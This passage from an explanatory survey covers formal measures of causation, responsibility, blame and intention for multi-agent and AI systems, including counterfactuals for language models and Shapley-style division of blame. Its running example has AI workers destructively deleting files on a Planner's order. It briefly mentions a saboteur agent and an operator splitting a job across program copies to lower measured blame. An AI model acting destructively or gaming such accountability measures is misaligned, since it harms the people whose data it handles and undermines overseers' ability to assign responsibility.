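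With both assumptions, the range for the drugs is 0.5 to 0.6. But these assumptions exclude the case of different strains, where A's failure makes B's success more likely. Lally and colleagues allow users to drop either assumption if an expert thinks it doesn't hold.

The width of the range depends mainly on how random the process is. In a grid world with little randomness, the average width was 0.08 with both assumptions and 0.10 with neither. In a more random version, it was 0.55 with both and 0.65 with neither, and in the sepsis simulator it was about 0.14 either way. Uncertainty also accumulates over a long run, so moderate ranges at each step can leave the final outcome very uncertain.

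The probabilities may also be estimates. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) extends the bounds to cover this case. One test bounded the total reward that a better policy would have earned in observed runs of a grid world. The true average was 333.

| Source of the probabilities | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
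|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simulated runs | 183 | 398 |
| 1,000,000 simulated runs | 241 | 389 |
| Exact probabilities | 249 | 387 |

A million runs remove nearly all the uncertainty about the probabilities. Even with exact probabilities, a gap remains because the causal model is unknown, and more runs can't close it.

In the same work, Lally and colleagues look for the fewest action changes that would have achieved a chosen expected reward under every compatible model. In one run that ended in a fire, changing one action kept most of the counterfactual paths out of the fire, but none reached the goal. Changing two actions let more than 60% of the paths reach it. They describe such a set of changes as a robust counterpart to an actual cause, because it must improve the expected result across all the models instead of changing the outcome in one known context. Gumbel-max models often underestimated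 the number of changes needed, which could distort any measure of responsibility based on that number.

### Language models and recorded noise

Investigators may be able to record a language model's noise instead of inferring it. At each step the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and a program called a sampler uses them to pick one at random. Chatzi and colleagues built a Gumbel-max sampler and stored the state of its random number generator at every token. They could then change part of the text and generate the rest with the original noise. Reusing the original seed isn't enough, because an edit may change the number of tokens, and the random numbers would then no longer line up with the text.

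Llama 3 8B-Instruct wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a treasure island and ends up alone and full of regret. Chatzi and colleagues changed her name to Maeve. The story diverged after a few words with fresh noise, but stayed the same for longer with the original noise, though it ended with Maeve reunited with her lost love. Because the noise was the same, the different ending in that run was due to the change of name. In a larger test with 2,000 prompts and two models, text generated with the original noise was consistently closer to the original text than text generated with fresh noise. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the same method to student writing, replaying the recorded noise after changing the target score in the prompt.

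If only the text survives, investigators have to infer the noise. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) sample Gumbel noise that would have produced the observed text. They acknowledge that other mechanisms would give the same probabilities but different counterfactuals, and defend their choice partly because it has long been used in research on decision-making. The Gumbel mechanism is an assumption unless the sampler is known to work this way.

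Holding the noise fixed for each token can give misleading answers about an agent's choices. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. We ask what the agent would have done if it had met a lion, where option 2 is to face the animal. The usual method makes the token "2" more likely because the agent chose it before, so it predicts more reckless behaviour from an agent that was cautious.

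Pona and colleagues instead infer the noise behind the meaning of the action, such as whether it was cautious or brave, and then choose an action in the new situation that fits. Their method needs only samples from the model, not access to its internal workings, and in their tests it kept the meaning of actions more consistent than the token-level method. However, someone has to choose the categories of meaning. If investigators have the recorded noise and want to know what the program would have output, token-level replay is still the right test, even when the result depends on how the options were numbered.

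## Degrees of responsibility, blame and intention

An event is either an actual cause or it isn't, so a definition of causation can't express the idea that one cause mattered more than another. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, therefore proposed a degree of responsibility. An event that isn't a cause of the outcome has degree 0. A cause has degree

$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of changes we have to make to the actual situation before the outcome depends on that event.

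In the 6–5 election, each of Mr. B's voters has degree of responsibility 1, because each vote is decisive without any other vote changing. In the 11–0 election, five others must switch before any one vote becomes decisive, so each voter has degree 1/6. In a 1001–0 win, each has degree 1/501. The degrees don't have to add up to 1, because they measure how close each vote came to deciding the result, and all six winning votes in the 6–5 election were decisive.

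The 2004 formula counts only the variables whose values we change, so Suzy's degree of responsibility depends on the model. In the three-variable model of the broken bottle, we have to change Billy's throw, so her degree is 1/2. In the model with the "hits" variables, we only have to hold $BH$ at its actual value, which doesn't count as a change, so her degree is 1. Chockler and Halpern concede that this contingency may be unreasonable, since Billy's throw is accurate but still misses. If we rule out this contingency, her degree is 1/2 again.

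Halpern later revised the formula to fit his 2015 definition of cause. The degree of responsibility is $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of variables in the cause and the contingency, including any whose values we don't change. Suzy's degree is 1/2 in both models. We count both throws in the smaller model, and her throw and the frozen variable in the larger one. The results for the elections stay the same.

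### Blame as expected responsibility

A degree of responsibility depends on the facts, including facts that the agent couldn't have known. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the degree of responsibility that the agent should have expected before acting:

$$\sum_{(M,u)} \Pr(M,u) \times dr(M,u).$$

Here each pair $(M, u)$ is a causal model and context that the agent considers possible, $\Pr$ is its probability, and $dr$ is the act's degree of responsibility if that pair is the true one.

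Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. One rifle holds live bullets and the others hold blanks, but nobody knows which rifle has the live bullets. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the other nine have 0, but all ten have degree of blame 1/10. If the marksman with the live bullets were certain that his rifle held blanks, he could have degree of responsibility 1 and degree of blame 0.

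An agent's degree of blame depends on which beliefs we use to calculate it. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The doctor's blame is 0 if we use what the doctor believed when prescribing the drug. A lawyer may reply that the danger was well documented and the doctor should have checked. Blame is high if we use the beliefs the doctor ought to have had. We could also use the doctor's beliefs after the death, which will usually make the drug seem a more likely cause. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have treated each of these three sets of beliefs as relevant.

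In the deletion case, Worker 1's deletion has degree of responsibility 1/2 under the later formula, because we must hold Worker 2's inaction fixed. If Worker 2 would have ignored the order, the degree would be 1. So if Worker 1 believes there is a 0.7 chance that Worker 2 would obey, its degree of blame is $0.7 \times 1/2 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.65$. If the Planner had good reason to believe that the files were spare copies, its degree of blame is 0, although its order has degree of responsibility 1.

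### Responsibility in team plans

An agent may take several actions, so we need a rule for combining them. Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, give an agent the highest value of

$$\frac{m}{k}$$

over all the causes it takes part in, where $m$ is the number of its own variables in the cause and $k$ is the size of the cause and contingency together.

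Alechina and colleagues apply degrees of responsibility and blame to plans that list a group's tasks, who should do each one, and what has to happen first. A task gets done if its preconditions hold and the agent assigned to it is willing to do it. Suppose one contractor has to prepare a road, a second has to lay cables, and then the first has to surface the road. None of this happens. The cable contractor never had a chance to start, so we can't tell whether it would have done the work. If it was willing, the other contractor's two failures are the whole cause, and the cable contractor's responsibility is 0. If it was unwilling, there were three failures and its responsibility is 1/3. Its degree of blame depends on how likely we think each possibility is. Alechina and colleagues suggest presuming that agents were willing unless there is evidence against it.

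Such plans are also easier to analyze than causal models in general. If every task has only one way of becoming possible, we can compute degrees of responsibility in polynomial time. For causal models in general, deciding whether a degree reaches a given level is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete. The polynomial-time result depends on simple equations in which doing one task never prevents another. The deletion case doesn't have that form, because Worker 1's deletion prevents Worker 2's.

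The $m/k$ rule still works there if we use the causes and contingencies from the Dec-POMDP definition. The Planner scores 1, because its order is a cause without any contingency, and Worker 1 again scores 1/2. Worker 2 appears only in a contingency and scores 0, although it was ready to do what Worker 1 did.

### The agent that would repeat its error

Triantafyllou and colleagues found a loophole in this rule: it assigns less responsibility to a more persistent assassin. An assassin who poisons the water once and would not try again scores 1, because the victim would have lived without that act. The assassin with two chances scores only 1/2, because the rule also counts the second attempt that we have to block. With ten chances, the score would be 1/10.

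Their repair leaves an agent's own actions in the contingency out of the count. It also averages over all the pairs of a cause and its witness, because an agent that could have changed the outcome in many ways had more power over it than the single best pair shows. The degree of responsibility becomes

$$\frac{\sum_c b_c \, (m_c / k_c)}{\sum_c b_c}, \qquad k_c = |A_c| + |W_c| - w_c.$$

For pair $c$, $|A_c|$ and $|W_c|$ are the sizes of the cause and contingency, $m_c$ and $w_c$ count the agent's own actions in each, and $b_c$ is a weight. Triantafyllou and colleagues tried four ways of setting the weights:

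- count each distinct cause once, using the pair that gives the agent its highest score;
- count each combination of a cause and its alternative actions once, choosing the pair in the same way;
- count every pair equally;
- weight every pair by how much it would have improved the outcome.

The deletion case has two pairs, one for the Planner's order and one for Worker 1's deletion. With equal weights, the Planner gets $(1 + 0)/2 = 1/2$, Worker 1 gets $(0 + 1/2)/2 = 1/4$, and Worker 2 gets 0. The Planner could have prevented the loss alone, but its score is below 1 because the average includes the second pair, in which it plays no part.

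To see the effect of the repair, we can merge the two workers into one agent that deletes the files at step 2, then checks at step 3 and would delete them if they were still there. We then compare this agent with a worker that would not have checked.

| | Worker that tries once | Worker that would retry |
|---|---|---|
| $m/k$ rule | 1 | 1/2 |
| Repaired rule, equal weights | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Being ready to retry halves the worker's score under the $m/k$ rule but doesn't change it under the repaired rule, because the blocked retry is the worker's own action.

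The repair works only if we attribute the repeated attempts to the same agent. Two separate workers have a combined score of 1/4, while one worker that retries has 1/2. An operator could therefore lower the total by giving the backup job to a second copy of the same program.

The choice of weights can affect the degrees of responsibility as much as the repair does. In the five-card game of Goofspiel that ended 0–0, the $m/k$ rule gives the first agent 1 and the second 1/2. The repaired rule, applied with equal weights to the game's 19 pairs, gives the first about 0.32 and the second about 0.61. The second agent could have won the game for its team in more ways, although each required some further change.

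Counting pairs also makes the result depend on how the modeller lists the options. Suppose the Planner could have asked for confirmation instead of sending the order, and this would also have saved the files. There are now three pairs, so weighting them equally raises the Planner's score to 2/3 and lowers Worker 1's to 1/6. Counting each cause once keeps the scores at 1/2 and 1/4.

### Blameworthiness and the cost of acting otherwise

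Suppose Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. He did nothing, and Tom died. Bob's inaction is a but-for cause of the death, and he knew it would be. His degrees of responsibility and blame are therefore both 1, although most people wouldn't blame him.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, take account of the cost of acting otherwise. They first measure how much more likely action $a$ makes the outcome $\varphi$ than an alternative $a'$ would:

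$$\delta = \max\bigl(0,\ \Pr(\varphi \mid a) - \Pr(\varphi \mid a')\bigr).$$

These are the probabilities of the outcome if we set the action to $a$ or $a'$. The blameworthiness of $a$ relative to $a'$ is then

$$\delta \times \frac{N - \max(c(a') - c(a),\, 0)}{N},$$

where $c$ is the expected cost of an action and $N$ is a number larger than any of the costs. The agent's blameworthiness is the highest value that any alternative gives.

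The modeller chooses $N$, and a larger $N$ gives cost less weight. If giving up his life has a cost of 99 for Bob and doing nothing has a cost of 0, his blameworthiness is 0.01 when $N = 100$ and about 0.9 when $N = 1000$. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that this choice is somewhat subjective.

Blameworthiness applies to one outcome at a time. Suppose six people will die if an agent does nothing. If the agent pulls a lever, five will still die, but the sixth will die with a probability of only 0.2. An agent who does nothing has blameworthiness 0 for the five deaths and, if pulling the lever requires no sacrifice, 0.8 for the sixth. As with the degree of blame, we can use the probabilities that the agent should have had. Someone who drives after several beers may honestly think an accident unlikely, but we wouldn't use that estimate to judge their blameworthiness.

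For praise, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare a good act with a default such as doing nothing, rather than with every alternative, and they assign more praise when the act requires a greater sacrifice. If they compared it with every alternative, Bob would deserve full praise for Tom's survival on any day when he didn't shoot Tom.

If Worker 1 believes there is a 0.7 chance that Worker 2 will obey, refusing the order would lower the probability of loss from 1 to 0.7. Worker 1's blameworthiness is then 0.3 if refusing costs nothing, and 0.24 if refusing costs 20 and $N = 100$. If Worker 1 is certain that Worker 2 will obey, Worker 1's blameworthiness is 0, although Worker 1's degrees of responsibility and blame are both 1/2.

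Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this kind of result. They discuss a case of Harry Frankfurt's in which Jones poisons Smith while Black waits nearby, ready to persuade Jones to shoot Smith if the poisoning doesn't happen. If Black was certain to succeed, Jones's blameworthiness for the death is 0, even though he caused and intended it. They defend this partly by arguing that such certainty is unrealistic, and that any doubt about Black makes Jones blameworthy to some degree. This defence is weaker for software, because if Worker 2 is a copy of Worker 1 with the same instructions, Worker 1 could be almost certain of what Worker 2 would do.

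A related problem arises when many people overfish and the stock collapses. A fisherman who justifiably expects the others to overfish has very low blameworthiness, because his restraint would probably change nothing. If they all justifiably expect this, almost no blame falls on anyone, though together they could have saved the fish. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest assessing the fishermen as a group first, but the group's blame must still be divided among its members.

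### Intention

Blameworthiness doesn't distinguish harm that an agent wanted from harm that was a side effect. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count an action as intended if the agent had a choice and expected no alternative to be better. To test whether the agent was trying to affect certain outcomes, they suppose that those outcomes would be the same whatever the agent did. If some alternative would then be at least as good for the agent, those outcomes were the agent's reason for acting.

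For example, Louis plants a bomb where his cousin Rufus will have lunch with Sibella. He gains 100 units of utility if Rufus dies and nothing if Sibella dies, and would lose 200 by going to jail. Louis would have no reason to plant the bomb if Rufus were going to die anyway, but he would still plant it if Sibella were. So he intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

The test needs refining if Louis gains 50 from each death. Whichever death we treat as settled, he still wants the other, so he seems to intend neither. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that would remove his reason to act if they were all settled. That set contains both deaths, so he intends both. They also require the intended result to be the best one the agent thought possible. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation is trying to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend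 the patient's death if the operation fails, because the surgeon thought the patient could survive.

Whether an agent intends an outcome can depend on which variables the model uses. Suppose an agent diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track, where it will kill one. On an ordinary side track, the agent acts to save the five and doesn't intend the one death, because the agent would have pulled the lever even if the track had been empty. In a variant, the side track loops back towards the five, and the trolley stops only if it hits the one person. The agent then intends the hit but not the death if the model has separate variables for them, and intends the death if one variable represents both.

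The same difficulty arises with Worker 1. Suppose Worker 1 values carrying out orders and doesn't care about the files. It would still want to complete the order if the files were going to be lost anyway, so it doesn't intend the loss. A saboteur who wanted the files gone would have no reason to act in that case, so the saboteur does intend the loss. Both would leave the same log, and their motives can't be distinguished in a model that uses a single variable for completing the order and losing the files.

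### How people divide responsibility

In the triangle game, designed by Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado, four players each estimate the number of triangles in a complex figure. Participants then rate each player's responsibility for the team's result from 0 to 10. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) reports that Chockler and Halpern's formula predicted the ratings better than a but-for test. Ratings fell as more changes were needed to make a player decisive. But participants also blamed a player more for a larger error, even when the size of the error did not affect the team's result.

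People might produce the same pattern by sharing a fixed amount of responsibility equally. Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *Finding fault*, tested this with teams of four. In one version, a team won if C and D both succeeded at their tasks and at least one of A and B did too. Suppose A fails and the team loses. If only C succeeded, the formula gives A a responsibility of 1/2, because changing D's result alone would make A decisive. If only B succeeded, A gets 1/4, because the results of B, C and D would all have to change. Three players failed in both cases, so equal sharing would give A the same blame. Participants blamed A more when C was the one who succeeded, as the formula predicts.

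When everyone failed, participants' judgments departed from the formula, which gives A and C the same degree of responsibility, 1/3. Participants blamed C more. Only one smallest set of changes makes A decisive, while two make C decisive. This gives some support to counting several routes to a different outcome, as Triantafyllou and colleagues do, though not necessarily to their exact weights.

Lagnado and colleagues then ran an experiment with 40 people recruited online. Players had to click on a moving dot a certain number of times, and the teams varied in size and in how many players had to succeed. Before anyone had played, participants rated how critical player A was. They gave high ratings when the team couldn't win without A, and lower ones when other players could succeed in A's place. They then saw results from nine sets of four challenges and rated A's responsibility.

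With A's criticality held constant, the average ratings were 48 when two changes were needed to make A decisive, 58 when one was needed, and 82 and 90 in two cases where A was already decisive. Criticality also mattered. In two cases that each required two changes, the averages were 31 when A was less critical and 54 when A was more critical.

Across all the challenges, the formula's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.77. Combining the formula with a simple measure of criticality raised this to 0.90. Replacing the formula with a but-for test in the combined model still gave 0.89, so these overall figures provide little evidence that people count changes. The better evidence is that people gave considerable responsibility to players who weren't decisive, which a but-for test can't explain.

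People's ratings sometimes reversed the formula's ranking. When all four members of a team failed, people held A more responsible if everyone had needed to succeed than if one success would have been enough. The formula gives A a responsibility of 1/4 in the first case and 1 in the second. People also distinguished between players who were equally critical and decisive. They gave A an average rating of 95 when it would have taken three changes to make A no longer decisive, and 84 when it would have taken one.

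These players acted independently in a low-stakes game, which is quite different from a Planner giving orders. *Responsibility for influencing others* (Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu, 2026) studied influence directly. In three experiments, people assigned more responsibility to those who could influence others, and more still to those who knew about their potential impact. The first finding fits the Planner's high score under the formulas, but the formulas count knowledge towards blame, not responsibility.

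*If not me, then who?* (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2024) explains responsibility judgments by the probability that the outcome would have been different if someone else had taken the person's place. The model predicts less responsibility for someone who is easy to replace, as Worker 1 was. Wu and Gerstenberg tested it in three experiments, each with 50 people judging agents and 50 judging objects. They later reported in a corrigendum that they had not assigned people to the two groups at random, which weakens comparisons between them.

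People's judgments of AI systems depend on factors that these measures leave out. *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration* (Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg, 2024) used simulated cases of semi-autonomous driving. Participants considered how unexpected an action was, what would have happened otherwise, and how much each agent had actually contributed to the outcome. The degree of responsibility has no separate term for the size of a contribution.

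*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports that when the researchers swapped the roles of a human and an AI system, participants consistently judged the human to be more of a cause, even when both performed the same action. Swapping the labels would not change the results of the formulas. Participants also judged the developer to be a strong cause, despite the developer's distance from the outcome, and this lowered their ratings of the human user but not of the AI. In Chockler and Halpern's formula, adding a developer whose work was also necessary for the harm would leave the user's degree of responsibility unchanged.

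## Dividing blame within a group

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition can assign almost no blame to anyone when a whole group overfishes. Suppose 100 fishermen share a lake, the fish will die out if ten or more fishermen overfish, and all 100 do. Any 91 of them could have saved the fish by holding back together. To account for such joint action, researchers score every subset of the group by how much it could have improved the outcome, then use the scores to divide the blame among the members. The methods come from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide the gains or losses from working together.

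### The shortfall

Let $J(\pi)$ be the total reward that a group can expect if its members follow the policies $\pi$, with later rewards counting slightly less. If $\pi^b$ stands for the policies they actually followed and $\pi^*$ for the best possible ones, the group's shortfall is

$$\Delta = J(\pi^*) - J(\pi^b).$$

For a subset $S$ of the agents, the score is

$$\Delta_S = \max_{\pi_S} J(\pi_S, \pi^b_{-S}) - J(\pi^b).$$

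This is the most that the members of $S$ could have gained by changing their policies together while everyone else kept theirs. The others may still act differently, because their policies respond to what they see.

In Mu and Najib's example of two cars at an icy junction, each car's score is its chance of stopping if it had braked, which is 0.8 for the first and 0.4 for the second. The score for both together is 0.88. We can't use each car's own score as its share of the blame, because the two add up to 1.2, which is more than 0.88. The sum is too high because it counts twice the crashes that either car could have prevented on its own.

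### Group blameworthiness

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, add beliefs and costs to this idea. They start from a set of beliefs $E$ about what was going to happen, and compare it with each alternative $E'$ that the group could have brought about by coordinating. The fishermen might have installed sensors, for example, or agreed on fines. The blameworthiness of a group $G$ for an outcome $\varphi$ is the largest value, over all the alternatives it could have achieved, of

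$$\max\bigl(0,\ \Pr\nolimits_{E}(\varphi) - \Pr\nolimits_{E'}(\varphi)\bigr) \times \frac{N - \max(c(G,E') - c(G,E),\, 0)}{N}.$$

As in the definition for individuals, $N$ controls the weight given to the cost $c$, which now includes the cost of coordinating. If no two fishermen speak the same language, that cost is so high that the group's blameworthiness is close to 0.

To divide a group's blameworthiness among its members, Friedenberg and Halpern propose three axioms:

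- *efficiency*: the members' shares add up to the blameworthiness of the whole group;
- *symmetry*: renaming the members doesn't change their shares;
- *strong monotonicity*: if a member adds at least as much to the blameworthiness of every subset in one situation as in another, its share is at least as large in the first situation.

H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value satisfies all three. Lloyd Shapley had introduced this rule in 1953 for dividing the benefits of cooperation. A member's share is the average amount by which its arrival would raise the group's score if the members joined one at a time in random order. If the 100 fishermen are alike, each receives a hundredth of the total.

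Friedenberg and Halpern illustrate the definition with a committee of seven that rejects a good bill. Four yes votes would have passed it. One member who voted no believed each of the other six had a 60% chance of voting yes. She also believed any $n$ members could raise everyone's chance by $5n$ percentage points through social pressure, at a cost of $100n$, and that changing her own vote would cost her another 2,000. On these beliefs, the committee's blameworthiness is 0.39 and her share is 0.073. If changing her vote had cost only 500, her share would be 0.12. If she thought social pressure would add only $3n$ points, the committee's blameworthiness would fall to 0.317, but her share would rise slightly to 0.079, because her vote would matter more.

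The result depends on whose beliefs and costs we use, and a group has no obvious beliefs of its own. Friedenberg and Halpern allow either one member's beliefs or those that society thinks a reasonable person should have. They also mention a more basic objection from the philosopher David Cooper, who argued in 1968 that we can't always divide collective responsibility, just as we can't say how much of a stew's flavour comes from each ingredient. Someone who agrees with Cooper would reject efficiency, at least in some cases.

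### Axioms for agents that act over time

Friedenberg and Halpern's definition allows each agent only one action. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, divide the shortfall $\Delta$ of agents that act repeatedly in a multi-agent Markov decision process. Writing $\beta_i$ for agent $i$'s share, which can't be negative, they consider these axioms:

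- *validity*: the shares never add up to more than the shortfall, $\sum_i \beta_i \le \Delta$;
- *efficiency*: the shares add up to exactly the shortfall, $\sum_i \beta_i = \Delta$;
- *rationality*: no subset receives more blame than it could have prevented, so $\sum_{i \in S} \beta_i \le \Delta_S$ for every $S$;
- *symmetry*: $\beta_i = \beta_j$ if $\Delta_{S \cup \{i\}} = \Delta_{S \cup \{j\}}$ for every $S$ that contains neither agent;
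- *invariance*: $\beta_i = 0$ if $\Delta_{S \cup \{i\}} = \Delta_S$ for every $S$, which means that the agent never adds anything;
- *contribution monotonicity*: if $\Delta_{S \cup \{i\}} - \Delta_S$ is at least as large in one situation as in another for every $S$, then so is $\beta_i$;
- *performance monotonicity*: if agent $i$ switches from $\pi_i$ to $\pi_i'$ while the others keep their policies, and $J(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) \ge J(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$, then $\beta_i' \le \beta_i$.

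Performance monotonicity is new in their work. It makes sure that an agent can't increase its own blame by adopting a better policy.

### Five rules

*Marginal contribution* assigns each agent blame equal to the amount it could have gained alone, $\beta_i = \Delta_{\{i\}}$. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) uses a similar comparison to train agents to avoid unwanted side effects. It compares the penalty in the current situation with the lowest penalty the agent could have achieved.

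*Max-efficient rationality* treats rationality as a fixed limit and assigns as much blame as possible within it:

$$\max_\beta \sum_i \beta_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in S} \beta_i \le \Delta_S \ \text{ for every } S.$$

There may be several solutions. For the two cars, shares of 0.8 and 0.08 are allowed, but so are 0.48 and 0.4, so we need a further rule to choose between them.

The *Shapley value* for $n$ agents is

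$$\beta_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[\Delta_{S \cup \{i\}} - \Delta_S\bigr].$$

For the two cars, it gives the same figures as Mu and Najib, 0.64 and 0.24. Mu and Najib score subsets the other way round, by supposing that the agents in a subset keep their policies while everyone else acts to minimize the harm. The Shapley value is the same under both methods.

The *Banzhaf index* uses the same formula but gives every subset the weight $1/2^{n-1}$. It therefore averages over subsets instead of orders.

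*Average participation* is a rule that Triantafyllou and colleagues designed. It first identifies the pivotal agents, meaning those that add something to at least one subset. It then divides each subset's score equally among the pivotal agents in that subset and averages the results over all non-empty subsets:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^n - 1} \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{c_i}{1 + \sum_{j \in S} c_j}\,\Delta_{S \cup \{i\}},$$

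where $c_i$ is 1 if agent $i$ is pivotal and 0 otherwise.

| Axiom | Marginal contribution | Max-efficient rationality | Shapley | Banzhaf | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Efficiency | no | no | yes | no | weaker form |
| Rationality | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Symmetry | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Invariance | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
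| Contribution monotonicity | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Performance monotonicity | yes | no | no | no | weaker form |

### The rules applied to the deletion case

In the deletion case, the Planner alone could have prevented the loss, and so could the two workers together, but neither worker could have alone. Every subset that contains the Planner therefore scores 1, as does the pair of workers, and each worker alone scores 0.

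| Rule | Planner | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Max-efficient rationality | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Banzhaf | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| Average participation | 1/3 | 4/21 | 4/21 | 5/7 |

We can find the Shapley values by considering the six orders in which the agents could switch to their best policies one at a time. The Planner's switch saves the files in four of these orders, all except the two in which both workers switch before it. Worker 1's switch saves them in only one order, where Worker 2 switches first and the Planner last. Worker 2's switch also saves them in only one order, where Worker 1 switches first and the Planner last.

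Under the Banzhaf index, the agents' blame adds up to more than the loss. Average participation leaves 2/7 of the loss unassigned. Marginal contribution assigns the full loss here, but all of it to the Planner, for the same reason that only the Planner's order passes the but-for test by itself.

If coordination has a cost, as in Friedenberg and Halpern's definition, the workers' shares fall. Suppose that the agents know all the facts and the Planner could have withheld the order at no cost, but getting both workers to refuse would have cost half of $N$. The pair then scores 1/2, and the Shapley shares are 5/6 for the Planner and 1/12 for each worker. If the workers had no way to coordinate, the Planner would bear all the blame.

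### Why no rule has every desirable property

Triantafyllou and colleagues proved that no rule satisfies efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity together. In their proof, two agents each choose 0, 1 or 2. They earn nothing if both choose 0, and they earn 2 if both choose 2 or if one chooses 2 and the other 0. They earn 0.9 for any other combination.

Suppose both agents choose 0, so the shortfall is 2. Either agent could have raised the pair's earnings to the full 2 by choosing 2 instead, so symmetry and efficiency require a share of 1 each. Now suppose agent 1 chooses 1 instead. The pair earns 0.9 and the shortfall falls to 1.1. Agent 2 can no longer improve the result, because the pair earns 0.9 whatever agent 2 chooses. Invariance therefore requires agent 2's share to be 0, and efficiency requires agent 1 to bear the whole 1.1. Agent 1's share has risen from 1 to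 1.1 even though its new choice improved the result.

We therefore have to give up at least one of these properties. The Shapley value violates performance monotonicity, which is awkward if we want agents to improve in order to avoid blame. Marginal contribution violates efficiency. It initially gives each of these agents a share of 2, and the shares add up to twice the shortfall.

Average participation weakens both. Instead of the whole shortfall, it assigns the average score of the non-empty subsets, a property called *average efficiency*:

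$$\sum_i \beta_i = \frac{1}{2^n - 1}\sum_S \Delta_S.$$

Its guarantee that an improvement won't raise an agent's share holds only if the same agents remain pivotal. In the example, agent 2 stops being pivotal, but agent 1's share still falls from 1 to about 0.73. It would rise to about 1.07 if the other combinations earned 0.4 instead of 0.9.

Triantafyllou and colleagues proved that average participation is the only rule that satisfies average efficiency, symmetry, invariance and two further axioms. Both of these compare situations 1 and 2 in which the same agents are pivotal:

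- *participation monotonicity*: if $\Delta^1_{S \cup \{j\}} \ge \Delta^2_{S \cup \{j\}}$ for every $S$, then $\beta^1_j \ge \beta^2_j$;
- *relative participation monotonicity*: if agents $j$ and $k$ are both pivotal or both not, and $\Delta^1_{S \cup \{j\}} - \Delta^2_{S \cup \{j\}} \ge \Delta^1_{S \cup \{k\}} - \Delta^2_{S \cup \{k\}}$ for every $S$ that contains neither, then $\beta^1_j - \beta^2_j \ge \beta^1_k - \beta^2_k$.

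These axioms are harder to justify independently than symmetry or invariance. They take into account how badly a subset containing the agent fell short, even if the agent added little to the subset's score.

### Uncertainty about policies

Investigators often have to estimate the agents' policies from their behaviour, and a wrong estimate can raise an innocent agent's share of the blame. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose an axiom named after the jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A method is *Blackstone-consistent* if uncertainty about the policies never raises any agent's share. Formally, $\hat\beta_i \le \beta_i$ for every agent $i$, where $\hat\beta_i$ is the share under uncertainty and $\beta_i$ is the share the same rule would give if the policies were known.

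To achieve this, we list the policies that are consistent with the evidence and give each agent the smallest share it would have under any of them. In the deletion case, suppose we know only that Worker 2 would have deleted any files it found with a probability $q$ between 0.7 and 1. The Shapley shares are then

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{q}{6}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{q}{3}, \qquad \tfrac{q}{6}$$

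for the Planner, Worker 1 and Worker 2. If the true value is 1 and we guess 0.7, we give Worker 1 about 0.27 instead of 0.17. The Blackstone-consistent shares are about 0.62, 0.17 and 0.12. They use $q = 0.7$ for the Planner and Worker 2 but $q = 1$ for Worker 1, and they leave 0.1 of the loss unassigned.

We can keep the total blame from being too high by assuming the best-performing policies that fit the evidence, since the estimated shortfall then never exceeds the true one. But one agent's share can still be too high. In the deletion case, the loss is 1 whatever the value of $q$, so this method still lets us choose $q = 0.7$ and blame Worker 1 too much.

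### Should Worker 2 share the blame?

Worker 2 deleted nothing, but the Shapley value, the Banzhaf index and average participation all assign it as much blame as Worker 1. Any symmetric rule would do the same, because adding either worker to the empty set leaves the score at 0, and adding either to the Planner leaves it at 1. We therefore can't determine from the scores which worker deleted the files.

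This makes sense if we want to know which policies to repair. Worker 1 could not have saved the files by refusing the order, because Worker 2 would have obeyed it. In another run, Worker 2 might reach the files first. An operator who replaced only Worker 1 could therefore still lose the files.

It makes less sense if we want to know who was responsible for this loss. The rules also lower Worker 1's share because Worker 2 was careless, which is hard to defend. If Worker 2 would have ignored the order, the Shapley shares would be 1/2 for the Planner, 1/2 for Worker 1 and 0 for Worker 2. Because Worker 2 would have obeyed it, Worker 1's share is only 1/6, although Worker 1 did the same thing in both cases.

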